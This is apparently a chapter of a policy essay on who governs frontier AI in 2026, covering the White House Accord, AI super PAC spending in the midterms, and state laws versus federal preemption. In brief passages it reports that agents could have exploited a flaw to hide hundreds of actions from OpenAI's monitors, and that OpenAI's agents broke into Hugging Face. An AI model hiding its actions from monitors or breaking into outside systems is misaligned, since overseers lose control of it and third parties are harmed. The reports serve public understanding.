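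When a few companies own the most advanced AI systems, each owner's decisions matter more, but the owners may also be easier to govern. A legislature that wanted to change how people used personal computers in the 1980s would have had to regulate millions of households. A legislature that wants to change how frontier models are trained has to regulate only a few companies, and inspectors could visit the large data centers they use.

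### The White House Accord

The US government has so far asked these companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's combined company.

The one-page document describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models during training and use for risks such as the ability to help with biological attacks or attempts to break into computer systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works and fix any problems. An independent auditor should make its own assessment, and a committee of the company's board should oversee both. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards.

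The Accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no penalties or certification process, and gives no federal agency the job of checking compliance. It also leaves open who the auditors will be and what they must test. A company could comply by paying an auditor of its choice to apply a standard that the company had helped to write. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that companies can "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

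A voluntary promise can still have some legal consequences. A regulator could accuse a company of deception if it falsely told customers or investors that it had hired an auditor. But the company could avoid that accusation by openly changing its policy, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who are to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. On 3 December the group met the companies that signed the Accord, and they agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor, and to announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim to" have a board committee review its compliance.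 These deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises, but they do not change the consequences for a company that hasn't.

It is also unclear how much the Accord adds, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already committed to independent evaluators, as Maggie Eastland (2026) notes in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. It was a bigger change for the government, since Trump had dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as "a hoax". Eastland connects his new interest in safety with the approaching elections. In one poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter rules. If she is right, public opinion influenced the president, but only enough to produce an Accord that the companies are free to ignore.

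The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), warns that the companies' promise to meet regularly may raise antitrust concerns. It reports that plaintiffs have already sued over an alleged agreement to "pace" AI development. Competition law limits what rival companies may agree to, even when they give safety as the reason. Unlike the owners, Congress could require all the companies to slow down, or pass an exemption that lets them agree to do so.

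### Whether lawmakers have chosen to leave these decisions to companies

A serious objection to the idea that companies govern AI without a vote is that their private decisions rest on public law. OpenAI can withhold a model because the law treats the model as its property, and Mark Zuckerberg can outvote Meta's other shareholders because the law allows shares with extra votes. Legislatures wrote or accepted these rules and can change them. A parliament may leave release dates to companies, as it leaves menus to restaurants, because it thinks companies are better at choosing them.

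Kornbluh's account of communications law supports the objection. Older communications companies, from network operators to publishers of content, had specific duties to the public, while digital companies have few or none. Governments once imposed such duties, so their absence today looks like a political choice. Officials have also applied existing law to AI companies. OpenAI could not easily have reorganised in 2025 if the elected attorneys general of Delaware and California had opposed it. They obtained conditions, including a safety committee that can stop a model's release. Florida's attorney general has gone further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*.

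But a legislature's silence does not always mean that it has made a choice. Some researchers had measured power by looking at who won contested government decisions. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people also have power when they can keep a subject from coming up. They gave the example of a professor who decides to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then sits in silence, perhaps because he is afraid of seeming disloyal or expects to stand alone. The minutes would show no conflict, and a researcher who read them might conclude that everyone liked the policy.

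*Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963) distinguishes a nondecision from a decision not to act. A council that debates a smoke ordinance and rejects it has made a decision. If residents hate the smoke but nobody raises the issue, because the rules and customs of local politics make the effort seem hopeless, there is no decision for researchers to study.

Critics replied that nobody can observe a decision that never came up. Matthew Crenson gave a partial answer in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana that both had badly polluted air. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, passed a law against it in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson found that U.S. Steel had hardly needed to campaign, because local politicians expected it to object. The two cities may have differed in other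 ways, but the comparison gives a reason to think that Gary's inaction did not mean its residents were content.

AI safety was on the American agenda in 2026. Trump openly defended self-regulation, several states passed laws, and Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover much the same ground as the Accord. On safety testing, then, the federal government mostly seems either to have decided not to act or not to have decided yet. Companies did influence the details, through the ordinary kind of power in which one side gets more of what it wants from a decision that everyone can see. In June Trump signed an order for a voluntary government review of new frontier models. PPC Land (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for the review and that the final version allowed 30, after objections from the industry.

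Ownership, access and prices fit Bachrach and Baratz's description better. The Accord covers none of them, although they affect who benefits from AI as much as safety testing does. But a lack of debate proves little unless people have a grievance, and the September poll on who should decide AI's future is only weak evidence that they do. A comparison like Crenson's would be more convincing. Researchers could check whether legislatures in places that depend heavily on one AI company raise these subjects less often than legislatures elsewhere where public opinion is similar.

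A legislature might also be unable to decide even if it wanted to. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, Scott Veitch (2025) argues that AI is moving towards this point. In his account, the law authorises companies to build the technology. The technology then acts in ways that courts cannot classify as legal or illegal, because an autonomous system has no legal personality and does not respond to punishment. He expects authoritarian states to have the same problem as democracies.

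His argument is strongest for software that runs on many computers with no identifiable operator. It is much weaker for frontier models, because a court that cannot punish a model can still fine the company that runs it or order the company to stop. OpenAI's pauses show that people could halt the training, but their control was imperfect. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from its monitors. OpenAI has told them that it fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. A law addressed to a company cannot guarantee control of a system that the company cannot fully control itself.

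Legislatures may also be unable to make these decisions because they act too slowly. OpenAI judged Astra's cyber risk within days of the test results, and no legislature can debate and pass a law that quickly. But legislatures can give an agency standing authority to act in an emergency. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, without needing a vote in Congress.

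Congress could give an agency similar authority over AI models. If it did and the companies obeyed, that would be good evidence that Congress had been able to decide all along. If most members privately wanted such a law but didn't propose it because they expected the industry to punish them, Bachrach and Baratz's account would explain their silence better than free choice would.

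## Campaign spending against votes: the captured democracy model and the US elections of 2026

If members of Congress stay silent about AI because they expect the industry to punish them, they are probably thinking of the next election. Two networks of AI executives, investors and safety advocates spent more than $100 million on the 2026 American elections as voters were turning against AI. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 model of captured democracy gives a reason to expect such spending. In the model, an elite that faces voters has to spend more to get its way, and under some conditions it spends just enough more to cancel out their votes.

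### A contest between an elite and the citizens

The model contains a small elite and a much larger group of citizens. Acemoglu and Robinson had landowners and farm workers in mind, but the argument applies to any small group with a lot to gain from economic rules. Citizens prefer rules under which landowners compete for workers and wages are high, while the elite prefers rules that let landowners hold wages down and keep the difference.

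In each period, every member of the elite first decides how much to spend on effective political power, for example on lobbying or bribes. Chance then determines how well the citizens organise. In a democracy the citizens also get a fixed amount of extra power, because they have the vote and outnumber the elite. The side with more total power sets the economic rules and decides whether the country will be a democracy in the next period.

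Citizens could spend money too, but in the model they never do, because each would gain too little from it. Suppose favourable rules are worth $1,000 to either side. Ten landowners would gain $100 each, while 10,000 workers would gain 10 cents each. If a dollar of spending raises a side's chance of winning by one percentage point, a landowner who spends a dollar gets back $1 on average, while a worker gets back a tenth of a cent.

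### How extra spending can cancel the vote

A member of the elite keeps spending as long as another dollar brings in more than a dollar. Let M be the number of members, s the amount each one spends, k the power that a dollar buys, and d the democratic bonus. The elite's net power is then:

k × M × s − d

The elite wins if its net power at least matches the citizens' organising strength in that period. Each member stops spending when:

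k × (rise in the chance of winning per unit of net power) × (value of winning to one member) = 1

The value of winning is the same with or without democracy, because the winner gets the same rules and the same choice of the next regime. If a dollar also buys the same amount of power in both, the middle term must be the same in both too. Around the stopping point each extra unit of power adds less than the one before, so the middle term can only be the same if net power is the same. Without democracy d is zero, which gives:

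s (democracy) = s (no democracy) + d / (k × M)

Together, the members increase their spending by exactly enough to cancel the bonus, so their chance of winning does not change. Acemoglu and Robinson call this result invariance.

These invented numbers fit the model's assumptions. The elite has ten members, a dollar buys one unit of power, winning is worth $100 to each member, and democracy gives the citizens 10 extra units of power.

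| Elite's net power | Chance that the elite wins | Rise in that chance from one more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46% | 2.7 points |
| 10 | 67% | 1.6 points |
| 20 | 80% | 1.0 point |
| 30 | 88% | 0.6 points |

Without democracy, the members spend $20 in total, or $2 each, which gives them a net power of 20 and an 80% chance of winning. They stop there because another dollar would raise that chance by one point and so return exactly a dollar. If the country becomes a democracy and they still spend $20, their net power falls to 10 and their chance of winning to 67%. But at that level another dollar returns $1.60, so they increase their spending to $30 in total, or $3 each, which brings their chance of winning back to 80%. The citizens have gained the vote and lost nothing, but they win no more often than before.

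A larger bonus can even make the elite more likely to win. Winning lets the elite end democracy and avoid the cost of competing in it, so a bonus that raises this cost also raises the value of winning.

### When the result fails, and when democracy is captured

Invariance depends on strong assumptions, including that a dollar buys as much power in a democracy as in a nondemocracy. If the law limits what donors can do, or voters turn against candidates they associate with the donors, a dollar buys less and the elite recovers only part of the power it lost. The offset is also incomplete if each extra dollar costs an elite member more than the last, or if democracy strengthens citizens by something other than a fixed amount.

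The bonus can also be too large to cancel. If even a badly organised public would beat the elite by a wide margin, no member of the elite can profitably spend enough to change the result. The elite may then stop spending, and democracy becomes permanent. But if members expect one another to spend heavily, they may still find it worthwhile to do so.

In this basic version, an elite that wins also abolishes democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson make the model more realistic by assuming that changing the political system takes more power than changing the economic rules. This can produce a captured democracy, in which the elite is strong enough to set the economic rules but too weak to end elections, sometimes for a long time.

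Under some further assumptions, the elite gets its preferred rules more often in a democracy than without one. An elite that already controls the political system is fairly safe, so more spending adds little to its security. In a democracy, the same spending does more to raise its chance of taking control, and the power it buys also helps it win on economic rules. This result requires that each extra unit of power always adds less than the one before, and that citizens get enough other benefits from democracy to want to keep it. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that with less restrictive assumptions, the elite may do no better in a democracy than without one.

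In the case of AI, the elite are the companies' owners and investors, and the rules are the laws that govern AI. If the model fits, the owners should spend more as public demand for regulation rises, and the rules should stay roughly the same. The 2026 elections test whether campaign spending can counter voters' demand for regulation. They cannot test the whole model, because lobbying and private access to officials also count as effective power, and because the model is about who sets the rules rather than who wins seats.

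### What the AI donors spent

Most of the money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them. Super PACs report to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

The donors were divided, whereas in the model the whole elite wants the same thing. Leading the Future, whose donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws. Public First, which received money from Anthropic and its chief executive, wanted stricter safeguards. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, spent far more than either network, but to elect Republicans rather than to influence AI policy.

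The table gives the totals that NDTV Profit and The Straits Times' *US midterms* reported after the vote on 3 November.

| Spender | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | at least $54 million | 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, with two races still uncalled |
| Public First | more than $63 million | 10 of its 17 candidates for Congress won |
| Elon Musk | more than $445 million | his candidate lost the Texas Senate race, where he spent $205 million |

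Other published figures differ widely, probably because the larger ones include pledges and money for affiliated groups. Leading the Future initially announced $140 million in commitments, and Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* put the amount it raised in 2025 at more than $125 million. Federal records show much less. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) lists $39.3 million in cash on 1 January 2026, $25.2 million in receipts through the end of March, and $51.1 million in cash at that point. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), based on FEC data, reports that the committee had by then raised $75.5 million since its launch. All but about $500,000 came from Andreessen, Horowitz, and Brockman and his wife, Anna. Brockman later backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million.

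The $54 million also seems to include more than advertising. Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter tracking technology money in politics, lists $37.3 million in independent expenditures by the network, which are payments for advertisements and other messages for or against a candidate. That is close to the sum of two figures journalists reported separately, $27.4 million for primaries and about $10 million for the general election. The network raised roughly $75 million and finished with just over $20 million, so it spent about $55 million. The difference between that and the independent expenditures, around $18 million, probably went on staff, consultants, state races and other costs.

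Adding up the filings of every committee would count some money twice. Leading the Future gives money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It buys no advertisements itself. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that $24.5 million of the $25 million Think Big had raised by mid-October came from Leading the Future.

The $63 million figure for Public First comes from the group itself. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites White's tracker, which puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. If Leading the Future spent $37 million of that, Public First and the others spent at most $42 million, and the rest of Public First's total must have paid for something other than messages about federal candidates.

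The records may also be incomplete. Leading the Future's affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors. Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes the centre's unproven allegation, made in a complaint to the FEC, that Think Big and American Mission hid their payments behind shell companies.

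Even the highest totals are small for companies this valuable, which is hard to explain if the elite treats politics as an investment, as the model assumes. The political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked in 2003 why there is so little money in American politics, and concluded that most donors give because they enjoy taking part rather than to buy policy. Another possibility is that AI companies have cheaper ways to get what they want, such as good relations with the president.

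### The Bores primary

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety. He was running in the June primary in which Democratic voters would choose their candidate for a Manhattan seat in Congress. The seat was safe for Democrats, so the primary's winner was almost certain to be elected.

FEC data confirm that Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. Estimates of the spending in his favour vary. Fortune (2026) counted $19 million from all the super PACs that favoured AI safety, while NDTV Profit put Public First's share at $15 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept, found that the two networks together spent $21.3 million on the race, which leaves about $13 million for Public First. By all of these estimates, Bores's supporters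 outspent his opponents, but he still lost.

The attack's effect is unclear. Bores was not a front-runner when it began, and Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, judged that it helped his campaign by giving him an enemy. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and in his victory speech he told the AI companies that he would not take his cues from either side. Leading the Future spent $8 million on the attack, but Lasher may support AI regulation just as Bores would have.

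The money may instead have been meant to deter lawmakers. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" them out of taking political risks on AI safety. If she is right, the effect would be bills that other politicians decided not to propose, which Bachrach and Baratz thought researchers would overlook. One attack could frighten hundreds of legislators, even if its target was going to lose anyway.

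The attack also caused problems for the donors. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman cancelled his second donation. Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it in October and promised to give nothing more. In the model, a member of the elite loses only the money he spends. These donors also risked their relations with staff and political allies, which makes a full offset less likely.

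### Why win rates mislead

Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races for Congress (85%), while Public First's won 59%. These rates are very weak evidence of the money's effect, because the groups chose different kinds of races.

Suppose a group backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 winners even if its money has no effect. Leading the Future's record looks much like this. It spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and many of the candidates it backed had little record on AI. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested general election races.

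White's *Election results* shows how much choosing easy races can raise a group's success rate. She looked at primaries for 88 of the seats where AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had spent money. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them (91%), but 28% of the money had gone to the losing side. They won many cheap races and lost some expensive ones, so their success rate is higher when measured by seats than by dollars.

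A donor may have good reason to support a candidate who is certain to win, because the candidate may be grateful or at least take the donor's calls. This is a way of buying access to members of Congress, and no one can tell from the election result whether it worked.

### South Carolina and the national swing

Among competitive general-election races, Leading the Future's network spent the most in South Carolina, where President Trump supported Darline Graham, a Republican senator. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost with 46.5% of the vote in a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

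NDTV Profit reported that the network spent more than $4.1 million on her, but Stan's figure of $4.8 million fits the federal data better. Transformer lists $2.51 million from Building the Future, a super PAC that started advertising only in mid-October, and American Mission spent more than $2 million. The lower figure may come from an earlier count. On 1 December, the latest financial report for Building the Future in Transformer's tracker covered only the period up to 30 September, before the group had raised any money, so South Carolina voters who saw its advertisements could not learn from that report who had paid for them.

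Andrews's victory may not show that voters defeated AI money, because other causes could explain it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and in 2026 voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. Democrats also won Senate races in Texas and Ohio, which Trump had carried by about 14 and 11 points. Late money tends to go to candidates who are already in trouble, so Graham's weakness may have prompted the spending on that campaign.

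Comparing the two AI networks helps to separate these causes. Stan reports that, in Fortune's count of the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. If voters had mainly been judging candidates on AI, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Party therefore seems to have mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. The comparison is rough because there were few races and each network chose its own candidates.

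The same caution applies to Musk. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* puts his spending on Texas Republicans at roughly $224 million. The Straits Times gives $205 million, and the difference may reflect other races in the state. James Talarico, the Democrat who won the Senate seat, relied on a national network of small donors, whereas the citizens in the model never pay for politics. Democratic candidates in the competitive Senate races raised and spent more than their Republican opponents, so these contests were not simply money against votes.

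In California, the better-funded side appeared to win. Early results pointed to the defeat of Proposition 40, a proposed one-time tax of 5% on billionaires' wealth to pay for health care. Opponents, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, raised more than $375 million and outspent supporters by 250 to 1. This case fits the model better than any of the AI races, because a small group faced a large and certain loss and spent heavily to prevent it. Some voters may have opposed the tax for their own reasons, such as fear that rich people would leave the state.

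### What voters said about AI

Exit polls suggest AI mattered to many voters. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% of voters in exit polling called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision.

The 56% is surprising because AI came last among the issues in the September poll, but both results could be correct. People have to choose between issues when they rank them, whereas exit poll respondents can call several issues a major factor. The exit poll question also included data centres, which people may dislike because of their electricity bills, and that is also a worry about the cost of living. Opinion may also have changed between September and November.

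Neither poll measures how many people voted differently because of AI. A lifelong Democrat could truthfully call AI a major factor even if they would have voted for the same candidate had it never come up. To estimate the effect on the result, pollsters would need to find people who changed their vote and compare them with similar people who cared less about AI.

Politicians may respond to the result anyway. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden quoted by NDTV Profit, said members of Congress would fear voters on this issue more than the industry's money. A senator who believes Graham lost her seat because of AI has a reason to support regulation, even if the war in Iran mattered more.

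### Quiet politics and the primaries

AI donors seemed to do better in the primaries than in November. When CNBC counted, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won their primaries, one had lost and two had not yet had a primary.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper offers a possible explanation in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He studied the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted. He attributed this to low salience, meaning that few voters noticed or cared about the issue. Politicians had no reason to master a technical subject that would win them no votes, so they relied on the managers' expertise and often let them help write the rules. Managers found it harder to get their way on executive pay, an issue that angered the public.

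The advertising in 2026 suggests that AI donors preferred quiet politics too. The Tech Oversight Project collected more than 175 advertisements from AI super PACs, and most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). An industry that voters distrust gains little by reminding them that it paid for an advertisement. It can instead praise a candidate's record on taxes or immigration, then discuss AI with the candidate's office after the election.

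Primaries suit this approach. All the candidates belong to the same party, so voters cannot rely on party labels, and many know little about the people on the ballot. A few weeks of advertising can make one name familiar. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that Leading the Future itself thought its money was more effective in primaries for this reason. In November most people voted for their usual party, and by then AI had become a much more prominent issue.

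But the evidence that spending worked better in primaries is weak. The groups supported many candidates who were likely to win anyway. In the Illinois primaries in March, where AI and cryptocurrency companies spent millions of dollars, Fortune (2026) reported that they often lost. In the Bores race, the AI contest that got the most attention, the side that spent more lost. Leading the Future did help Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana win Republican primaries, but both lost to Democrats in November.

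Timing is another difficulty, because many of the primaries took place in the spring, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and before most of the anger over data centres. If money worked better then, it could be because AI was less salient, not because the elections were primaries. Researchers could compare primaries held in the same month in places where local news covered AI more or less heavily. If the donors' candidates did better where there was less coverage, after allowing for how strong they already were, that would support Culpepper's account.

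His account also suggests that business has its greatest advantage outside elections. In his cases, managers won through lobbying and expert committees when few people were watching. An industry that loses an election on a widely publicized issue can still do well when officials write the technical details.

### What the winners promised and what had become law

Several winners promised to act. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive group in the House of Representatives, said the new Democratic majority must make protecting Americans from "AI billionaires" a top priority. Senator Ed Markey promised many subpoenas. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat whom Public First had helped win a close primary, said she would regulate chatbots and demand federal standards for generative AI. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who wrote two of the most far-reaching state AI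 laws, will enter the House.

Some politicians who received the industry's money favour regulation. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, who then publicly backed state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. Ben McAdams, a Democrat from Utah and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Jimmy Panetta of California, who had nearly $600,000 in support, expressed concern about AI but stressed preserving American innovation, which is closer to what the donors want.

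None of the newly elected members of Congress could enact their campaign promises by December 2026, because the new Congress does not meet until January 2027. The state laws that Rutinel and Wiener are known for predate the election. The White House Accord remained voluntary.

Committees in the new House can begin investigations without the Senate or the president, so Casar's colleagues could act on some of their promises quickly. Passing a law is much harder, because it must get through both chambers and survive a possible veto by Trump, and most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, made the same point after the results came in. Under the 60-vote rule, 41 senators can block a bill that the House and most voters support, so an industry that mainly wants to prevent new rules needs the support of only 41 senators.

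## Which government may decide: local votes, state laws, federal preemption and voters abroad

An industry that can block bills in the US Senate still has to deal with state legislatures, town councils and foreign governments. Many of these have made rules for AI, while Congress has passed no general law on it. But a higher level of government can sometimes preempt a lower one, which means taking away its authority to make such rules. Officials elected at the lower level can then no longer act on the subject.

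### How influence changes when authority moves

Suppose a country has ten states of equal size. In one state 60% of voters want yearly audits of AI developers, and in each of the other nine 40% do. If the states decide, the first state gets its audits. If the national legislature decides and follows the majority, no state does, because support across the country is 42%.

The voters in the first state have lost influence, but voters as a whole may not have. A developer usually sells the same model everywhere, so one state's audits would also have affected the model used in nine states that did not want the audits.

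Voters are worse off if the national legislature takes the authority and doesn't use it. A law that forbids states to require audits but sets no national rule leaves everyone waiting for a legislature that may never take up the subject. The effect of preemption therefore depends on what replaces the state rules. A national law can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state rules.

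### What the states enacted

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers.

| Law | Signed | Main duties begin | Outside audits | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Not required | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | One, when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it | 72 hours |
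| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2028 | Every year | 72 hours |

The Illinois law covers companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) estimates that only a handful of companies qualify today. From 2027, they must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. From 2028, they must publish a safety plan, report on each new model and hire an independent auditor.

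Under Illinois's frontier AI law, the developer writes the safety plan. According to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026), the plan must explain how the company sets its danger thresholds, protects its unreleased models from theft and decides whether to release them. The law does not set the thresholds, and the auditor checks whether the company has complied. Under a law like this, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause training, as long as it published the change within 30 days.

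These laws may therefore change developers' conduct less than their length suggests. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic supported the Illinois bill and sent representatives to the signing. Leading developers also already published safety plans voluntarily. But a company that breaks a voluntary plan mainly risks its reputation, whereas in Illinois the attorney general can take it to court. The audits also go beyond what the industry wanted. TechNet, a group of technology executives, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements.

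California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI developers, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits. Under such a scheme, voters can influence the standards mainly through the attorney general.

Other state laws address particular harms and uses of AI. Texas, a Republican state, requires government agencies and health care providers to tell people when they are dealing with AI, and it bans developing AI that encourages suicide or crime. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026, although a technology trade group had asked him to veto it.

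### Washington's attempts to override state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a budget bill, without any federal safety rules to replace the state ones. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A second attempt to attach preemption to an unrelated bill also failed, according to PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption of State AI*.

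President Trump then tried to achieve much the same result without Congress. In an executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days and to deny some federal broadband money to states with laws on the list. He also asked two federal agencies to consider whether their own rules could override state law.

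An executive order directs federal officials, but it cannot repeal a state law. Officials were also slow to carry out much of this one. The Justice Department created its task force in January 2026, but in May National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* described the Commerce Department's list as stalled. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal law could implicitly override state laws such as Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of the administration's main moves was a statute.

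The administration has still put pressure on individual states. Colorado's 2024 law placed duties on companies that develop or use AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring and lending. Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case in April 2026 (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). The state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being (Jenner & Block, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 14 May, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a weaker law that mainly requires companies to notify people.

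Colorado might have weakened its law even without the lawsuits. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) notes that Governor Jared Polis expressed reservations about the original law the day he signed it.

In Utah, the White House opposed an AI bill before it could become law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed requiring large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and a House committee approved the bill without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that the bill was "unfixable", and it did not pass the Senate. Fiefia then challenged a sitting state senator in the June primary and won with 69.5% of the vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Voters may have chosen him for other reasons, but opposing the White House on AI clearly did not prevent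 him from winning a Republican primary.

Minnesota has so far kept its ban on AI tools that add realistic nudity to pictures of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued in July, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). In September a federal judge refused to suspend the ban, and xAI appealed. The judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and on the lack of irreparable harm, so the ruling did not settle whether the ban violates free speech (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

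### From a freeze to a federal floor

Only Congress could settle the matter with a national law, and proposals for one changed considerably during 2026. In March the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have placed a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build AI but still let states regulate how people use it.

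Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft offered something in return. Large developers would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records and systems. Fines could have reached $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Many voters who favour testing would have gained from the exchange, because the audits would have been twice as frequent as those in Illinois and would have applied nationwide. But the audits, like the freeze, would have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them.

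In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the Illinois law. If Congress passed the bill in 2027, that law's central duties would not yet have taken effect.

After the November elections, Trahan proposed turning this ceiling into a floor, so that stricter state laws would survive. Obernolte had not agreed by 1 December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, too few to pass most bills without Republican votes. At a debate on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor the privacy advocate Alan Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

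### One national market against rules that voters can reach sooner

Supporters of preemption argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave the example of online safety laws that require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it. He warned that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs and might withdraw from some states.

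The CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Nearly all of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI, and the figure depends on the CCIA's own assumptions. The worry about small businesses is reasonable for laws like Colorado's original one, which affected companies that merely used AI. It does not apply to the Illinois law's main duties, which have a $500 million revenue threshold that excludes small businesses.

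There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. California, New York and Illinois have about 20% of the American population, but lawmakers estimate that these states make up 40% of the country's AI market, so developers may follow their rules everywhere. Someone in Ohio would then use AI under rules made by state legislators she cannot vote for, whereas she can vote for members of Congress.

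Opponents reply that states can make the rules that Congress has not. State bills don't need 60 votes in the U.S. Senate, and Fiefia argued that states can try different approaches that Congress can learn from. He objected even to a temporary freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general also asked Congress for federal safety standards that leave state laws in place.

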